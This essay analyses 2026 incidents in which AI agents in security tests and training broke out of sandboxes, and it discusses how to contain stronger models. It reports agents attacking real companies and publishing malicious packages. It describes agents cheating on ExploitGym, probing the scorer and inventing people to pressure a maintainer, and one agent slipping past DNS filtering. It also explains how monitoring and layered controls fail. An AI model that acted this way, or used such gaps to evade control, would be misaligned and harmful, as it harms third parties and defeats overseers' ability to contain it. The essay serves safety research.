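Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, built security exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking through any isolation layer.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site through what appeared to be a basic flaw, then found and used credentials there. OpenAI (2026) states that the incident involved neither a sophisticated sandbox escape nor a zero-day.

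After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It described three incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and later found a fourth, in a set of runs that the first review had missed. Anthropic's September assessment covers all four:

| Claude model | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task |
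| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, in four runs, and reached a database of customer or other production data |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

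Anthropic contrasts its first three incidents with OpenAI's escape because Claude left through an open path. The attacks relied on simple weaknesses, such as poor passwords, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities.

One contractor, Irregular, built the exercises in the OpenAI case and Anthropic's four, so they should not count as five independent failures. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. The incidents are good evidence that one environment had a serious mistake, but they do not show how common such mistakes are.

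The earliest incident dates from January, and nobody noticed the open connection until July. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. A mistake that so rarely leads to an intrusion can easily go unnoticed in a few hundred runs, but a developer that does hundreds of thousands will probably see its consequences. Persistence also raises the chance of an intrusion. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which gave the model plenty of time to try targets other than the intended one.

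Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not make it safe to leave the model connected to real systems. In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures because the prompts had misinformed the models. It has since revised that view. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

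### Internet access given on purpose

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in its test so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

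AISI found no resulting harm. It ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out, so the incident did not test whether the machines could contain them. The agents already had the access they needed. AISI had not told them what they could and could not do with it, and its monitoring detected the activity only after three days, when unusual traffic left the network. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

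### Test scores and missing safeguards

The agents in OpenAI's incident were trying to pass a test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

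These incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would attack real systems in everyday use. In the tests, the agents were instructed to attack something, and the developers had switched off the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI later found that the instructions and supporting software used in its public products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic estimates that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Both companies assessed their own products after the incidents, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary.

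Safeguards affect how often an agent attacks a package server, but not whether the server withstands an attack. The first attempts at OpenAI did not come from security tests. On 8 May, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet and could not open some linked files, so it tried to break through the package server to reach them. It failed, but other agents succeeded less than three weeks later.

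## What a test with today's models says about stronger ones

OpenAI audited its own sandboxes in autumn 2026 using some of the strongest models in existence. They included an internal model and a then-unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (*数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网*, 2026). The sandboxes will soon have to contain those models' successors. Anyone who trains a new model faces this problem, because the models available to test the sandbox are older than the one that will run inside it.

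Discovery rates, which described human searchers earlier, also describe this problem. Suppose model A finds ways out of a sandbox at an average rate of R_A per hour of work. If A works for T hours and never gets out, the rule of three gives, with 95 percent confidence,

R_A < 3/T

This sets no limit for a stronger model, B, unless something is known about how the two compare. If B finds every flaw at most c times as fast as A does, then

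R_B < 3c/T

An operator who knew c could allow for it by testing c times as long. But if the sandbox has a flaw that B would find and A never would, no amount of testing with A would reveal it.

### How large the jumps have been

The best public measurement of such a jump comes from a test that Anthropic runs regularly on its models. Carlini and colleagues took about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with roughly 7,000 entry points where outside data can reach the code. Each model got one run per entry point, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next.

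| Severity | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview took over ten programs, all of them fully patched. Before that, a developer could have cited 7,000 runs in which Opus 4.6 never took over a program (level 5). By the rule of three, Opus 4.6's chance of a takeover was below about 1 in 2,300 per run. Mythos Preview's rate was about 1 in 700, more than three times that limit. Although the limit was valid for Opus 4.6, applying it to the next model would have understated the risk.

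The less serious crashes only roughly doubled, so they gave little warning either. Some of the ten takeovers may have used flaws that the older models also triggered but could not exploit, so the test does not show how much of the jump came from finding new flaws. The test also covered ordinary open-source software, while most isolation layers expose far less code than a typical media library.

Other comparisons between generations give very different values for c:

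| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym score | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | 1.5 times |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests | GPT-5: 27% | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 76% | 2.8 times |
| Root exploits for Linux | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | GPT-6 Cyber: 948 | 5.7 times |
| Exploits for Firefox | Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 | About 90 times |

The capture-the-flag scores in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* are only three months apart. Percentage scores also understate large jumps, because they cannot go above 100. An operator who tested ten times as long as seemed necessary would have allowed for most of these increases, but not the one in Firefox.

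A model can be more dangerous without being larger. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same tests. The research model's training had put more weight on persistence and on working with other agents. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system blocked its attempts to go further, while agents using the research model reached administrator-level access. The agents shared what they learned, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a company that tightens its sandboxes only when it trains a bigger model could easily miss a more dangerous model of the same size.

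### Whether the gains could be foreseen

If progress were predictable, operators could at least prepare for the next jump. Meserole (2026) argued in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, that the new cyber capabilities "should not have come as a surprise". Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

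Much of the argument rests on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60 percent to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026, including Opus 4.6, scored around 80 percent, and Mythos Preview then scored 93 percent. Meserole also cites a steady series of earlier AI discoveries. A system in DARPA's challenge found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep had found about 20 by that summer.

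This is good evidence that somebody should have been preparing, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular sandbox will hold. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the SWE-bench score rose by an ordinary-looking 13 points or so, while complete takeovers in Anthropic's test went from none to ten. A smooth rise in general skill can produce a sudden change in success at a task that requires getting several difficult steps right. Meserole also warns that many models now score so highly on public cyber tests that the tests no longer show improvements, which makes it harder to use them to forecast the next jump.

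Developers learn about some of these gains late. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. The company paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, so some work had been running under weaker ones.

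The model inside a sandbox also changes during training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced its research model, it found that the model had probed its surroundings more and more as the run went on. Probing sometimes helped the model complete a task, so training rewarded it. A sandbox that passed a test on the first day might contain a noticeably different agent by the last day.

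### What a tester has that a confined agent lacks

The strongest reason to think tests exaggerate the danger is that testers work under much better conditions. They have the source code, can restart after every crash, and can run a thousand copies at once, and nobody tries to stop them. A confined agent may have none of these advantages. If a weaker model fails with them, a somewhat stronger one may well fail without them.

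How much this is worth depends on the operator. In July OpenAI's agents managed without source code, and they pooled what they found. Confined agents also have some advantages. They deal with the real system, including temporary settings and forgotten passwords that a test copy may lack. They can also benefit from earlier break-ins. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model found key material and code that previous agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access without having to repeat the original attack.

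Detection is the tester's advantage that an operator can do most to preserve. Suppose each attempt to escape succeeds with probability p. If it fails, monitoring catches and stops the agent with probability q, and otherwise the agent tries again. The chance that it eventually gets out is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

| Chance of success per attempt | Stopped after 1% of failures | Stopped after 10% of failures |
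|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |

With these invented numbers, a model ten times as good at escaping raises the risk from 9 percent to 50 percent, and monitoring that catches ten times as many failed attempts brings it back to 9 percent. With no monitoring and no limit on attempts, the agent eventually gets out, even if each attempt is very unlikely to work.

OpenAI now runs detectors on its models' internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that estimate with hindsight, though, and the next agent may behave differently.

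An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An internal research model was supposed to identify a person from clues in a blog, a search task unrelated to security. When it got stuck, it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. The alarm went off within 15 minutes and a reviewer responded about three minutes later, 机器之心 reports. But the automatic stop did not work, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Monitoring detected the agent, but q in the formula counts only agents that monitoring also stops.

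METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. According to the same article, they found weaknesses that might have let hundreds of recent actions escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations have not checked this.

### How much several layers add

Operators can also make an agent break through more than one layer. Suppose a sandbox has three, and an agent has a 5 percent chance of getting past each of them over the course of a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

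0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a shared weakness that lets the agent past all three at once. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

or about 1 in 50. That is 160 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared weakness. Even three perfect layers would barely improve it.

OpenAI's package server was a weakness of this kind, because all the other barriers let agents use it. An administrator account that controls both the virtual machines and the firewall would be another, as would a decompression library that several layers share. OpenAI's report on the incident calls for controls that are "multiple, overlapping, and independent". The company's new design has separate network restrictions around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines, and neither an agent's workload nor a compromised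 service is supposed to be able to change them.

A stronger model is itself a kind of shared weakness, because it is better at attacking every layer. If it doubles the chance of failure at each of the three, the chance that all fail rises eightfold, to 1 in 1,000. Uncertainty about the model matters even more. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the next model is about as good as the one in the test, and a 10 percent chance that it is good enough to break each layer half the time. The chance that all three fail is then

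0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.0126

or about 1 in 80, which is a hundred times the original figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the model is much better than expected. A fourth layer of the same sort would cut the original risk by a factor of 20, but it would only halve this one. An extra layer is worth more if it does not depend on the agent failing to find a flaw, as when a machine simply has no connection to the outside.

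### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

After the July incident, OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment. It required every workload there to run inside a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. This left agents with much less code to attack, but staff had to decide one by one which workloads could safely resume. In mid-August, many of those involving Astra were still waiting.

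The company went further after the September incident. The Hacker News quotes its new policy of training frontier models "with no internet access" until better safeguards justify more access. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) describes how models now practise browsing on a stored copy of the web. The pages are indexed and saved in advance, so an agent can search and click without affecting anyone outside.

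An agent that learns on saved pages may be worse at handling a web that changes while it works, though OpenAI has not said how much worse. The training system is also not fully cut off from the internet, because engineers need connections to run and monitor it, and any of these could give an agent a way out. Agents in OpenAI's audit found routes to the internet through flaws in services for metrics, logging and managing logins.

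Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. OpenAI has also set aside what it calls substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences. In November it announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security company, would do some of this testing with OpenAI's models. People with a different approach may find weaknesses that OpenAI's own teams miss, although they will be using the same models.

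Delaying training has probably been OpenAI's most expensive security measure. For two weeks in the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run while it did smaller ones and studied how the models behaved. In August, it wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. After the escape in September, it paused training again, for 11 days. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* covers that second pause.

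A pause is useful only if people use the time to find and fix flaws, as OpenAI seems to have done. Otherwise, the same flaws will still be there when the model is run later.

### Leaving a margin between tested and confined models

Many companies can test a sandbox with a model clearly stronger than the one it will hold, much as engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they expect. For example, a firm that uses a small, cheap model to sort invoices can have a leading model attack the sandbox first, and repeat the test when it upgrades the agent. The firm loses this safety margin if it replaces the small model with the latest one and relies on the old test results.

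The developer of the strongest model cannot test with a stronger one, because nobody has one, but there are partial substitutes. Testers can give today's model far more computing than a confined agent would have, though this works only for flaws that today's model is able to find. They can also give it control of the host machine at the start, as OpenAI did in one test, to simulate a stronger model that could have taken control itself. Testers then don't have to guess which flaw a future model will use to take over the host, but they still rely on today's model to carry out the rest of the attack.

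A developer can also test in smaller steps by saving a copy of the model at intervals during training and having each copy attack the sandbox before training continues. The sandbox then has to contain a model with only a few more days of training than the one that tested it, rather than a model a whole generation newer. Each test would delay training, and a copy that has learned to hide its abilities in tests would be a poor tester.

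OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to develop into safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has since made large-scale attacks by its own models part of the argument for future runs.

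Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets its specification, relies less on past searches, but the proof covers only what the specification describes.

### Whether these measures are enough

There are reasonable grounds for optimism. An agent in OpenAI's current training environment would have to escape a virtual machine, get through two separate network barriers and avoid an alarm, and most tasks give it no reason to try. Security has also improved. In July, staff noticed what was happening 11 days after the agents first reached the internet. In September they noticed within minutes, and the agent got much less access. OpenAI can use each new model for defence before outsiders can use it, so the gap in capability between tester and attacker should be smallest for released products.

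But the same incident is also a reason to be cautious about trusting a new design. On 18 August OpenAI had described network controls meant to withstand any single compromise. About a month later, a single gap in a filter allowed limited access, and the automatic stop also failed. Neither failure required an exceptionally strong model. The gap was a configuration mistake, and such mistakes will probably be no less common next year, when the models looking for them will be better.

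The measures should therefore be enough for most uses of a released model, because a company confining one can keep a real margin, install fixes and cut off nearly all network access if the work allows it. They are less convincing for training the strongest models, where there is no margin and the agent improves during the run. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training either, so more depends on the sandbox at that stage. Sandboxes are still the main safeguard that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists for research.

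Removing connections and code should protect against stronger models better than any test result does, because it doesn't depend on what the previous model failed to find. OpenAI has removed a lot, but it cannot remove everything and still train a useful agent. It has to rely on tests by weaker models for the rest, and it concedes that new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it difficult to argue for safety as rigorously as people do in aviation.
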